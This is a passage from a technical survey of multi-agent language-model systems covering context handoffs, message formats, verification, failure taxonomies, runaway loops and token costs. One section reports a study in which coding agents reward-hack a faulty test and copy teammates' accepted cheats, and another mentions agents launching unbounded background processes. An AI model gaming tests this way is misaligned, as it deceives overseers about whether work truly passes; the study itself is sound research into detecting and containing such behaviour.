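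In CORAL's system, N should count messages rather than agents, because each of the four agents besides the orchestrator can report many times. A long task with many failed searches could fill the orchestrator's context window even though the team is small. The orchestrator also processes this growing history again at every step, which adds to the cost.

A tree gets around the limit by placing intermediate agents between the workers and the top. Each one reads b reports and passes on a single report of its own, so the condition applies separately at each agent:

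bm ≤ W

In the example above, two layers with 100 reports per agent could cover 10,000 workers. The price is another round of summarising at each layer. Liu and colleagues also model a chain of agents that pass on an estimate without adding new evidence. If the first estimate has an error of v₀ (measured as mean squared error) and every handoff adds distortion σ²(m), the error after L handoffs is

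v₀ + Lσ²(m)

Liu and colleagues tested their wider theory in simulations, not with language models, and real messages do not lose information at the steady rate their formula assumes. But the formula gives a good reason to avoid intermediate agents that only relay text. They recommend sending everything straight to the central agent when it fits in one context window.

### How much of the history to pass on

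In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to brief a model that takes over unfinished work: the full history, the most recent part of it, or a structured summary of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The summary and the recent part were the same length. Across 739 tasks, each of six receiving models met all of a task's requirements most often with the full history and least often with the recent part. GPT-5.4, for example, did so in 57.9% of tasks with the full history, 52.1% with the summary and 44.7% with the recent part.

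Cutting off the beginning is a poor way to shorten an overlong message history, because a user's early decision can still apply a hundred messages later. However, Li and colleagues selected tasks that depended on the history, and that selection favours giving the model all of it.

In real work, some of the history consists of mistakes. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through software repairs and varied what the second model received. It always got the edited files. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, the full transcript did harm:

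| Switch | Claude: full transcript | Claude: files only | GPT: full transcript | GPT: files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger model | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker model | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

The percentages are the share of the quality gap between the weaker and stronger models that the combination recovered. Having the other model's reasoning helped weak models but hurt strong ones.

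This may apply to systems like CORAL's when they combine a strong orchestrator with weaker workers. The orchestrator may do best with the workers' results and little of their reasoning, while the workers may benefit from fuller explanations. But Ganz and colleagues studied one model taking over from another, and delegation may work differently because the orchestrator stays in charge and can ask questions.

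### PACT: actions, state and results

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, looked for a general rule for messages between agents. They first compared five kinds of message: the agent's full output with its reasoning, a reply from the same model with its reasoning mode turned off, only the conclusion, a brief summary, and only the work product (such as a plan or critique). They tested each with two agents that held different evidence for a question, and with a pipeline of a planner, critic, refiner and solver.

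No option was best in both settings. Conclusions alone worked fairly well in the pipeline, where the fixed order already makes clear what the previous output is for. They worked much less well for the two agents with split evidence, since a partner needs the evidence and an indication of what is still missing. Sending only the work product often gave the best answers in that setting, but the agents took more turns and used about three times as many tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that these messages lacked the cues agents use to end a conversation.

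Their own method, PACT, reduces each output to three fields before it enters the shared history:

1. Action: what the sender has done, or what the next agent should do.
2. State: the evidence or tool result that supports the message.
3. Result: the fact, solution or other output that the next agent can use.

The agent can still reason at length, but the other agents never read that reasoning. In one example, two agents have to determine whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, and one agent has a document about *Arthur's Magazine*. Its ordinary message is about 480 tokens of reasoning and polite explanation. With PACT, the agent uses about 40 tokens to quote the evidence that *Arthur's Magazine* began in 1844 and ask for the founding date of *First for Women*.

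PACT used 38.7% fewer tokens on average than the methods Huang and colleagues compared it with, and its answers were usually as good or better. That average includes a debate among four agents, which used four to five times as many tokens as PACT in the pipeline experiments. Compared with Chain of Agents, in which each agent reads only the previous agent's message, PACT used about 10 to 14% fewer tokens in the pipeline experiments and was about two percentage points more accurate. Most of the average saving therefore comes from comparison with wasteful designs, and a developer whose agents already pass on short messages should expect a smaller saving.

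All three fields were necessary. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, the full format scored 69.9 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The score fell to 64.9 without the action and 65.2 without the state. With only the result, it fell to 64.3, and total token use rose by 12.9% even though each message had fewer fields.

Huang and colleagues also added PACT to two existing programming agents, both running the small model Qwen3-14B on 500 software repair tasks. With PACT, OpenHands solved 115 tasks instead of 97 and used 10.3% fewer tokens per solved task. SWE-agent solved 121 instead of 128 but halved its input, from 314.6 million tokens to 156.0 million. In these tests PACT shortened what each agent carried over from its own earlier turns, so the results concern context in general more than messages between agents. They did not test PACT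 in systems that choose the next agent at run time, so its effect on an orchestrator like CORAL's is unknown.

### When more context makes an agent less reliable

Even with unlimited space, giving every worker everything could do harm, because a worker may use a result that is outdated or belongs to a different part of the task. *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 800 workflows, which average ten subtasks and nearly 18 required handoffs each. They cover the use of office and web applications, software repair, document research and mathematical proof.

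The benchmark scores two abilities, sharing and isolation. To measure sharing, Zhao and colleagues take subtasks whose required earlier steps have succeeded and count how often the worker receives the results of those steps, uses them and succeeds too. To measure isolation, they add one unsuitable item to the input of a worker that succeeded without it and check whether the worker still succeeds. The item might be an old version of a document, an unverified result or the output of a parallel branch.

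They then kept the model, workers and tools the same and varied which results each worker received. In the restricted condition, a worker received only the results its subtask required. In the full-context condition, it also received every earlier result that any worker had shared.

| Type of work | Sharing, restricted | Sharing, full | Isolation, restricted | Isolation, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
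| Applications | 84.0% | 86.7% | 97.1% | 72.4% |
| Software repair | 89.5% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 71.9% |
| Document research | 83.9% | 88.6% | 60.9% | 80.6% |
| Mathematical proof | 26.9% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In software repair, giving workers the full context barely changed sharing and made them much easier to mislead. In document research, it improved both the sharing and isolation scores. A plausible explanation is that extra documents let a worker check the unsuitable item against other evidence, while an extra version of a program file mainly adds a chance to pick the wrong one. The isolation scores may not be directly comparable between conditions because they include only workers that succeeded on the clean version, and these need not be the same cases in both.

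With full context, the share of software repairs completed from start to finish rose from zero to 16%, but the average share of steps that passed verification fell from 77.1% to 61.7%. Mean token use per task rose from 489,000 to 672,000. The median hardly changed (367,000 against 380,000), so most of the increase came from a minority of very long runs.

The restricted condition seems to strongly support careful concatenation when the dependencies between subtasks are known in advance. Zhao and colleagues had already worked out which results each subtask required, so a program could deliver exactly those. Engineers can do the same for a process they know well. For an unfamiliar question, a person or a system has to work out the dependencies during the task, and an orchestrator that writes messages is one way to do that.

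### Facts that only one agent holds

An orchestrator can pass on only what the other agents tell it. Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since the 1980s using "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member knows some facts that everyone shares and something that the others do not. The shared facts favour the wrong choice, so the group can find the right one only by pooling its members' knowledge. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of these studies that found groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones.

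The design suits language models because it separates communication from reasoning. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that a single agent given all the facts can solve each task. If a group with the same facts fails, the cause is therefore the interaction between its agents.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a test of this kind with several Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property, then voted. A group succeeded if a majority picked the better option. Each model took part in 400 episodes.

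Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so most models did worse after group discussion than they would have by chance. The tasks were designed so that the facts the agents had in common pointed to the wrong option, and the agents followed those facts.

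Anthropic describes two ways such a discussion can fail. An agent may never mention a fact that only it has, or it may mention the fact but defer to the others once they seem to agree. A fixed message format could help with the first problem by requiring every agent to list its evidence, as PACT's state field does. It would help less with the second, because the evidence is already in the conversation but the other agents give it too little weight.

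These groups had no orchestrator, so the result applies most directly to agents that talk as equals. In a star topology, the central agent could ask each worker what it knows before anyone proposes an answer, and then decide alone, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement. The single-agent score suggests a much simpler remedy for cases like these, where four short lists of facts fit easily into one context. A program could join the lists and give them to one agent.

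## Detecting and repairing errors

Agents will pass on some wrong information, however careful they are. To recover, a system has to detect the error and then decide which work to redo. A system can be good at one of these and poor at the other.

### Three errors in the GAIA logs

Ren and colleagues describe three cases in which a worker returned a flawed result without reporting a failure. CORAL's orchestrator detected the flaw each time, whereas OWL accepted the result and moved on to the next subtask.

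In the *Survivor* case, the orchestrator concluded that the entries without birth dates did not meet the user's request, so it added an explicit requirement for a complete list and then let the work continue.

In the second case, a web agent had to list the studio albums that Fiona Apple and Paula Cole released before 1999. It returned five albums with their years, including two from 1999, Apple's *When the Pawn...* and Cole's *Amen*. The orchestrator removed both, while OWL left them in the list that later subtasks used.

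The third case involved a spreadsheet of books. The reasoning and coding agent had to calculate reading speeds in words per day for books read in 2022, but it found no word counts. It used page counts instead and said so in its reply. Pages per day can rank the books differently from words per day, because some books have much more text per page. The orchestrator reported the problem to the planner, which wrote a new instruction to look up each book's word count online. OWL marked the subtask as done and continued with the page-based figures.

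An agent could find each error by comparing the reply with the request, because the replies contained an unknown date, a year of 1999 and a remark about page counts. A wrong birth date copied from an unreliable website would be harder to catch, because it looks like a correct one. Ren and colleagues also chose these cases to illustrate what their orchestrator does well, and they do not count the errors it missed or the sound results it sent back.

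### Would a check in the workflow have caught them?

A verification step after each subtask would probably have caught all three errors, although Ren and colleagues did not test OWL with one. For the albums, one line of code checking that every year is before 1999 would be enough. Code could also reject any *Survivor* winner without a birth date. The page counts are harder to check with code because the substituted values were plausible numbers. A model comparing the reply with the instruction could notice the substitution, but only because the agent had admitted it.

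Engineers cannot write the album check in advance because they don't know that a user will ask about albums, but a planner can write it when it splits the task. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) built such a planner into VeriMAP, the system they describe in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*. For each subtask, the planner writes Python checks for things like format and numerical limits, and checks in ordinary language for things that require judgement. A result has to pass all of them. They compared VeriMAP with a planned workflow without checks, and with one in which a model judged each result against the subtask's instruction.

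| Benchmark | No check | General check | Checks written by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across several articles) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The general check helped on four of the five benchmarks, so even a simple addition to OWL might have narrowed the gap with CORAL's system. The planner's checks helped most on the harder programming and mathematics problems, but they can also lower accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, accuracy on MultiHopRAG was 74.2% without checks, 79.0% with the general check and 64.6% with the planner's checks. One possible reason is that a bad test rejects correct work, and a planner can write a reliable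 test for a program or a calculation more easily than for an answer drawn from several articles.

A check can also be too lenient. Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond whether the output is good will approve it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which examines agents that carry out investigations, reports this kind of faulty verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap is to be expected, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually approved it at some point.

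*Maat* (2026) describes checks that ordinary code can make at every handoff, such as whether a required field is missing or whether names and other details still match between messages. These checks would have caught the missing birth dates if the code had treated "unknown" as missing, but they would not have caught the page counts.

### Deciding what to do again

The possible repairs differ in how much work they repeat and in what they assume went wrong.

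| Repair | What the system repeats | What it assumes about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | One step, with the same instruction | It happened by chance and may not recur |
| Resume from a checkpoint | Everything after the last saved state | The saved state is sound |
| Replan the whole task (OWL) | Potentially every subtask, including finished ones | The plan was unsuitable |
| Refine the instruction (CORAL) | One subtask, with new wording | The worker is capable but needs better directions |
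| Substitute another agent (CORAL) | One subtask, with a different worker | The first worker lacked a tool or an ability |

A **retry** suits faults that come and go. If a web request fails with probability p, k attempts all fail with probability pᵏ, so three attempts reduce a 30% failure rate to 2.7%. This assumes the attempts are independent. An agent looking for a page that doesn't exist will fail every time, and a model that has misread an instruction may well misread it the same way again.

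A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of the task's state. After a crash, the program loads the copy and continues from there. The copy also preserves any undetected errors. A checkpoint saved in OWL just after the web agent finished would have contained the incomplete *Survivor* list, labeled "done". Neither a retry nor a checkpoint undoes what an agent has done outside the system, so repeating a step that has already sent an email may send a second one.

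According to Ren and colleagues, replanning in OWL often means rerunning subtasks that had already succeeded, which uses more tokens. But replanning doesn't require an exact diagnosis, since a new plan might avoid a missing web page or a badly worded subtask that nobody had identified as the problem.

VeriMAP first tries the cheaper repair, which is to retry the failed subtask. A worker gets up to three attempts at a subtask, with its earlier results added to the context. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan and the system starts over, for at most five rounds. With four subtasks in every plan, the system could run its workers up to 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 times before stopping.

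Xu and colleagues also found that replanning raised VeriMAP's accuracy from 32.0% to 41.2% on Olympiads and from 31.1% to 40.5% on BigCodeBench-Hard. With the general check, replanning raised the Olympiads score only from 23.6% to 29.0% and did not improve the BigCodeBench-Hard score. Replanning probably helped more with VeriMAP's checks because they identify for the planner which requirement a result failed to meet.

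CORAL's orchestrator can make smaller repairs. When the web agent could not find the oldest closed NumPy issue that met a question's criteria, the orchestrator refined the instruction by adding a query for GitHub's advanced search, and the agent found the issue. When the web agent could not find when the "Regression" label was added, the orchestrator assigned the coding agent instead.

These smaller repairs depend on a correct diagnosis. In the reading-speed case, telling the coding agent to try again more carefully would probably have failed, because it had found no word counts in the file and had no search tool. The album case needed no new work, since the orchestrator could delete two entries. Ren and colleagues show that the orchestrator can pick a suitable repair, but they don't report how often it does.

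### The MAST failure taxonomy

Three cases are too few to show which errors are common. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did during a run. They began with more than 150 traces from five systems and grouped the failures they saw, without setting categories in advance. Three annotators then labelled small sets of traces separately and revised the category definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

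The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label more traces than people could read. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77. The public dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, eight benchmarks and five models. The proportions below are from the October 2025 revision of the paper.

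| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **System design (44.2%)** | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Being unaware of the termination conditions | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%)** | Resetting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
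| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| **Task verification (23.5%)** | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Verifying incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% |

The percentages are shares of all labelled failures, and one run can contain several. Repeated steps therefore account for 15.7% of failures, not necessarily 15.7% of runs.

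Other publications give different figures because the paper changed. The April 2025 version, based on about 200 traces, put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those numbers. Hayes's *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems* appears to get its 79% by adding the first two, although the second group concerns coordination between agents rather than specification.

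Hayes also describes the records as "production failure traces", but they come from benchmark runs. The often-quoted failure range of 41% to 86.7% comes from benchmark runs too. The lower figure is for AG2, a general framework for conversations among agents, on olympiad mathematics. The higher is for AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old, and were mostly tested on different benchmarks, so the range is weak evidence of how often current systems fail in production or which design fails less.

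### Which failures belong to which design

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each of the three groups to a place to check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result. Both designs need all three checks, but the definitions of the modes suggest that the two designs have different weak points.

A workflow's code can count steps, keep the history and end the run, which leaves agents fewer chances to repeat finished work or overlook a stopping rule. But a workflow doesn't recheck output that has passed a step, so it is vulnerable to poor verification. On one of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's prediction-market questions, the later stages of the pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

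The second group matters more in an agent-to-agent system, because agents have to ask for clarification, share what they know and act on replies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when agents keep private contexts, such as an agent never discovering that another has a capability it needs. It also argues that three MAST modes (losing the history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) do not occur in such systems because these modes require a shared process. This claim seems too strong for repetition, since GLM-5.2 agents often sent the same message again in the CypherMAS test.

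The category "inter-agent misalignment" covers more than agents misunderstanding each other. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, searched it for traces in which one agent clearly misjudged what another knew, needed or intended. They found 39 cases in 242 traces, after excluding 258 others in which the assistant's only partner was a program that ran code. In one case, a supervisor supplied account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token. The count is conservative because they required an identifiable better action for every case. Still, many failures in this category appear to be protocol or tool problems, which clearer messages between agents may not solve.

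### Conversations that go on too long or end too soon

Agents that respond to each other may never stop. Anthropic calls one form of this a reactive loop, in which one agent writes a finding, a second writes a follow-up, and the first responds to that, with no progress towards an answer. A writer and a verifier can also get stuck if the writer cannot fix what the verifier objects to. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports conversational loops among agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. In response to harmless requests, the agents also started background processes with no stopping condition.

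Fixed code can loop too. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 repositories of agent software for loops that nothing reliably stops, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one case, a program responded to each web search request by adding more text to the context and calling the model again. Its command to leave a loop ended only an inner loop, so the outer one continued until the model stopped requesting tools. Fewer than 1% of the repositories had a confirmed case, but the scan looked only for loops visible in the code, so it would miss two agents that keep answering each other without making progress.

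Most agent frameworks offer a limit on turns or steps. Hou and colleagues explain that developers sometimes leave it out, set it to a value that has no effect, or put it outside the loop. Suppose a worker may take 20 turns per assignment, but the orchestrator can give it any number of assignments. The worker's count restarts with each one, so the total number of turns has no limit.

Anthropic lists several stopping rules for agents that share their findings: a time budget, a set number of cycles without new findings, or an agent assigned to decide when the answer is good enough. The last two can save time but depend on judgement, and agents might keep counting a reworded finding as new. A hard limit on time or model calls for the whole run is useful in case these rules fail. CORAL's system has a 30-minute limit, and *POIROT* (2026) allows each agent eight model calls before prompting it to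 vote immediately.

When a run reaches its limit, the answer may still be wrong. Anthropic suggests handing the task to a person at that point, or returning the best attempt with caveats. CORAL submits the best answer so far, which suits a benchmark that penalizes a wrong guess no more than a blank, but a user needs to know that the agents ran out of time.

Agents may also agree too soon. On another of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's questions, an agent dropped a correct minority view after its peers criticized it. Limiting the number of rounds would not prevent this, and requiring agents to agree before they finish could encourage it. CORAL's orchestrator, for instance, must agree with another agent before it submits an answer. Saving each agent's answer before the discussion would at least leave a record of the disagreement.

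### When other agents copy an error

An error is harder to contain once other agents have read it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this using reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited code written to fit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as reward hacking if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

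Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the problem was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence and had no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

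Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a chat message about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label and 82% when it was labelled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the overall cheating rate was 12% when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

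Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is some reason to replace an agent with a fresh one after such an error instead of asking it to try again.

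Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat in all 84 cases in which it saw one accepted. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The rates may therefore be quite different for other models and other kinds of error.

These experiments did not test OWL or CORAL's system, but both can pass on a bad result. A workflow that forwards everything labelled "done" could automatically spread errors that had been accepted. An orchestrator can keep a bad result from other workers, but only if it detects the problem. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. With context concatenation, the program can remove them by leaving out any result that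 failed its check.

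## Counting the tokens

Checking for errors and repairing them both use tokens. An orchestrator that redoes only one subtask may still use more tokens overall than a workflow that starts over, because orchestration uses tokens even in runs where nothing goes wrong. Splitting the token count into parts helps to compare the two.

### The parts of the bill

The total for one run is

T = W + R + M + V

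W is the number of tokens agents use for work inside their subtasks, such as searching or writing code. R is the number they use to read context that earlier agents passed on. M is the number used for coordination, including everything an orchestrator reads and writes. V is the number used for checks and repairs. Context concatenation keeps M small because it needs no model call, but the workers still have to read the joined texts, so R can be as large as in any other system.

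*Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures token use in a system that designs a graph of agents for each puzzle and then uses an orchestrator to route between them. The agents' work took 46.4% of the tokens on the simplest puzzle type and 55.5% on the most demanding. Routing took 16.9 to 25.2%, and designing the graph took the rest. The paper concludes that most of the computation goes into solving the problem, but on the simplest puzzles routing and graph design together took more than half of the tokens.

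Checks can also use many tokens. *Tokenomics* (2026) breaks down token use by stage for 30 software tasks in ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. Code review, in which a programmer and a reviewer go back and forth, used more tokens than any other stage, including writing the code. Most of the tokens were input, as one would expect if every round of review sends the code through a model again.

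Some papers count only the text that passes between agents, which can make a design look cheaper than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two measures:

prompt tokens = the sum of |p_c| over all model calls c

edge-passing tokens = the sum of |o_u| × (number of recipients of u) over all agents u

Here |p_c| is the length of the prompt in call c, and |o_u| is the length of agent u's output. A 500-token report sent to three agents counts as 1,500 edge-passing tokens. If a developer removes two of the recipients, the count falls to 500. But if the remaining agent needs a much longer prompt to do the same job, the operator pays more. The number of prompt tokens reflects the operator's bill more closely, although it leaves out output tokens.

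When the budget is fixed, overhead reduces the amount of reasoning instead of raising the bill. *PACE* (2026) expresses the tokens left for each call as

B_eff = max(0, (B − ΣC) / (K · T))

where B is the total budget, ΣC is the combined cost of the agents' instructions, role headers and repeated histories, K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. Suppose the budget is 60,000 tokens. Three agents that each have 4,000 tokens of overhead and talk for two rounds get 8,000 tokens per call. A single agent with the same overhead gets 56,000 for its one call.

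### Why a long conversation costs so much

A model has no memory between calls, so an orchestrator has to reread its whole message history each time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, sends the whole conversation with every request.

Suppose the history grows by h tokens with each exchange, meaning an instruction and its reply. The orchestrator reads h tokens after the first exchange, 2h after the second, and Sh after the last of S exchanges. In total it reads

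h + 2h + … + Sh = h(1 + 2 + … + S) = h · S(S + 1)/2

The sum in brackets equals S(S + 1)/2 because the numbers pair up. The first and last add up to S + 1, as do the second and second-to-last, and there are S/2 such pairs. With exchanges of 2,000 tokens, the totals are:

| Exchanges | Text in the history at the end | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
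| 20 | 40,000 | 420,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2,550,000 |

Halving the length of each exchange halves the total token count, while halving the number of exchanges cuts it to roughly a quarter. A message format like PACT saves tokens in proportion to how much it shortens messages, but skipping unnecessary exchanges, as in direct dispatch, saves more when a run has many exchanges.

Workers also reread their own context. If a worker has p tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, it reads them at every call, so its input is

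Sp + h · S(S + 1)/2

Suppose a worker has 2,750 tokens of instructions and makes eight calls, each adding 500 tokens. Over the eight calls, it reads 22,000 tokens of instructions and 18,000 tokens of added text, for a total of 40,000. Counted once, the instructions and added text are only 6,750 tokens long.

The total is higher still when several agents read the same history. Dubey (2026), in *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination*, gives the number of tokens used in one step as nL + nR, where n agents each read a context of L tokens and write a reply of R tokens on average. If five agents each read the history from the first row of the table after every exchange, they read 150,000 tokens in total, instead of the 30,000 that one agent would read. Dubey also reports that 29 to 38% of tokens in production code-review pipelines are redundant, but gives no source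 for this figure.

Even a short message can use many tokens if it goes to an idle agent with a long history. Anthropic notes that a message from one Claude Code session to another that is idle starts a new turn, which sends the recipient's full context. A ten-word question to an agent with 100,000 tokens of history therefore uses about 100,000 tokens of input.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, whereas Ren and colleagues recorded actual token counts on GAIA. A task has five subtasks, and the worker on each one uses 40,000 tokens, including any earlier results it reads. In the workflow, a program passes on the results. In the messaging system, an orchestrator passes them on, and its history grows by 2,000 tokens per exchange.

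If nothing fails, the workflow uses 5 × 40,000 = 200,000 tokens. The messaging system uses 230,000 because the orchestrator's reading adds 30,000.

Now suppose one subtask fails. The workflow discovers this at the end and runs all five subtasks again, which costs another 200,000. The orchestrator has one subtask redone for 40,000 and reads its history a sixth time, when it is 12,000 tokens long, so the repair costs 52,000. If a run contains a failure with probability p, the expected costs are

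workflow: 200,000 + 200,000p

messaging: 230,000 + 52,000p

They are equal when

p = 30,000 / (200,000 − 52,000) ≈ 0.20

Messaging uses fewer tokens if more than about one run in five contains a failure. With five equally risky subtasks, that corresponds to a failure rate of only about 4% per subtask.

Much of this advantage arises because the workflow reruns subtasks that didn't fail. If it reran only the failed subtask, it would use an expected 200,000 + 40,000p tokens, which is fewer than messaging uses at every value of p. An orchestrator can also repeat work unnecessarily. If it had all five subtasks redone, it would use 200,000 tokens on the work and another 80,000 on reading its history, which would by then be between 12,000 and 20,000 tokens long.

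| Design and repair | No failure | One failure | Average if 10% of runs fail | Average if 50% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, redo one subtask | 200,000 | 240,000 | 204,000 | 220,000 |
| Messaging, redo one subtask | 230,000 | 282,000 | 235,200 | 256,000 |
| Workflow, redo everything | 200,000 | 400,000 | 220,000 | 300,000 |
| Messaging, redo everything | 230,000 | 510,000 | 258,000 | 370,000 |

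After a failure, the choice of repair changes the workflow's token use by 160,000. Replacing the workflow with messaging while keeping the smaller repair changes token use by 42,000. The repair policy can therefore affect token use more than whether agents write messages, and engineers can change the policy without adding an orchestrator.

The example assumes that each run has at most one failure, repairs always succeed, both designs pass results in the same way, and nothing is cached. The break-even point also depends on when the workflow detects the failure. If it stops as soon as a subtask fails and restarts, it wastes only the work done so far. This averages three subtasks, or 120,000 tokens, if each subtask is equally likely to fail. The break-even point then rises to 30,000 / (120,000 − 52,000), or about 44%.

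The calculation also assumes that the workflow detects errors without using any tokens. This favors the workflow, since OWL accepted the incomplete *Survivor* list. Adding a check need not remove the workflow's advantage, because a checking agent reads one request and one result instead of a growing history. With the smaller repair, the workflow still uses fewer tokens than messaging at every failure probability, as long as each check uses fewer than 6,000 tokens.

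### Prefix caching, and why tokens are not money

A provider can avoid much of the repeated computation. When a model processes text, it calculates intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to process later tokens. With prefix caching, as OpenAI describes it, the provider saves these states for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Each token's states depend on everything before it, so if one word changes near the top, the provider has to process everything after it again.

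Caching leaves the token count unchanged but lowers the price. Providers also charge more for output than for input, and some models cost much more than others. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists these prices in dollars per million tokens, as of December 2026:

| Model | Input | Write to cache (5 minutes) | Read from cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
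| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A million tokens on Opus 5.5 can cost from 20 cents to 20 dollars. Reasoning that the user never sees counts as output. A system with cheap workers can use several times as many tokens as one that runs entirely on an expensive model and still cost less.

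Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, so caching pays off only when something reuses the text. One reuse is enough. At a read price of a tenth of normal input, OpenAI calculates that processing the same text twice costs 1.35 times its normal price with caching instead of 2 times, and processing it ten times costs 2.15 instead of 10. For a growing history, with write price w and read price r relative to normal input, the cost becomes

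w · hS + r · h · S(S − 1)/2

The first part covers new text, which the system writes once per exchange, and the second covers rereading old text. The second part still grows with the square of S, but r makes it much smaller. On Opus 5.5, where r is 0.05, reading the history of 50 exchanges costs about $0.99 instead of $10.20.

Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes, counted from the start of the last request that used it. This favours workers, which tend to make calls in quick succession. If an orchestrator waits ten minutes for a web agent, its cache expires and its whole history is billed at the write price again. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, with writes at twice the normal input price. OpenAI's default for its recent models is at least 30 minutes, which is also the time limit for a whole run of CORAL's system.

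With caching, each 40,000-token subtask in the worked example costs the same as 10,100 ordinary input tokens, if every agent runs on Opus 5.5, all tokens are input, and the subtask has the makeup described earlier (eight calls and 2,750 tokens of instructions). The table is again for a workflow that reruns everything after a failure.

| Caching | Failure probability at which messaging becomes cheaper |
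|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Orchestrator only | 9% |
| Workers and orchestrator | 36% |
| Workers, with the orchestrator's cache expiring before every call | Never |

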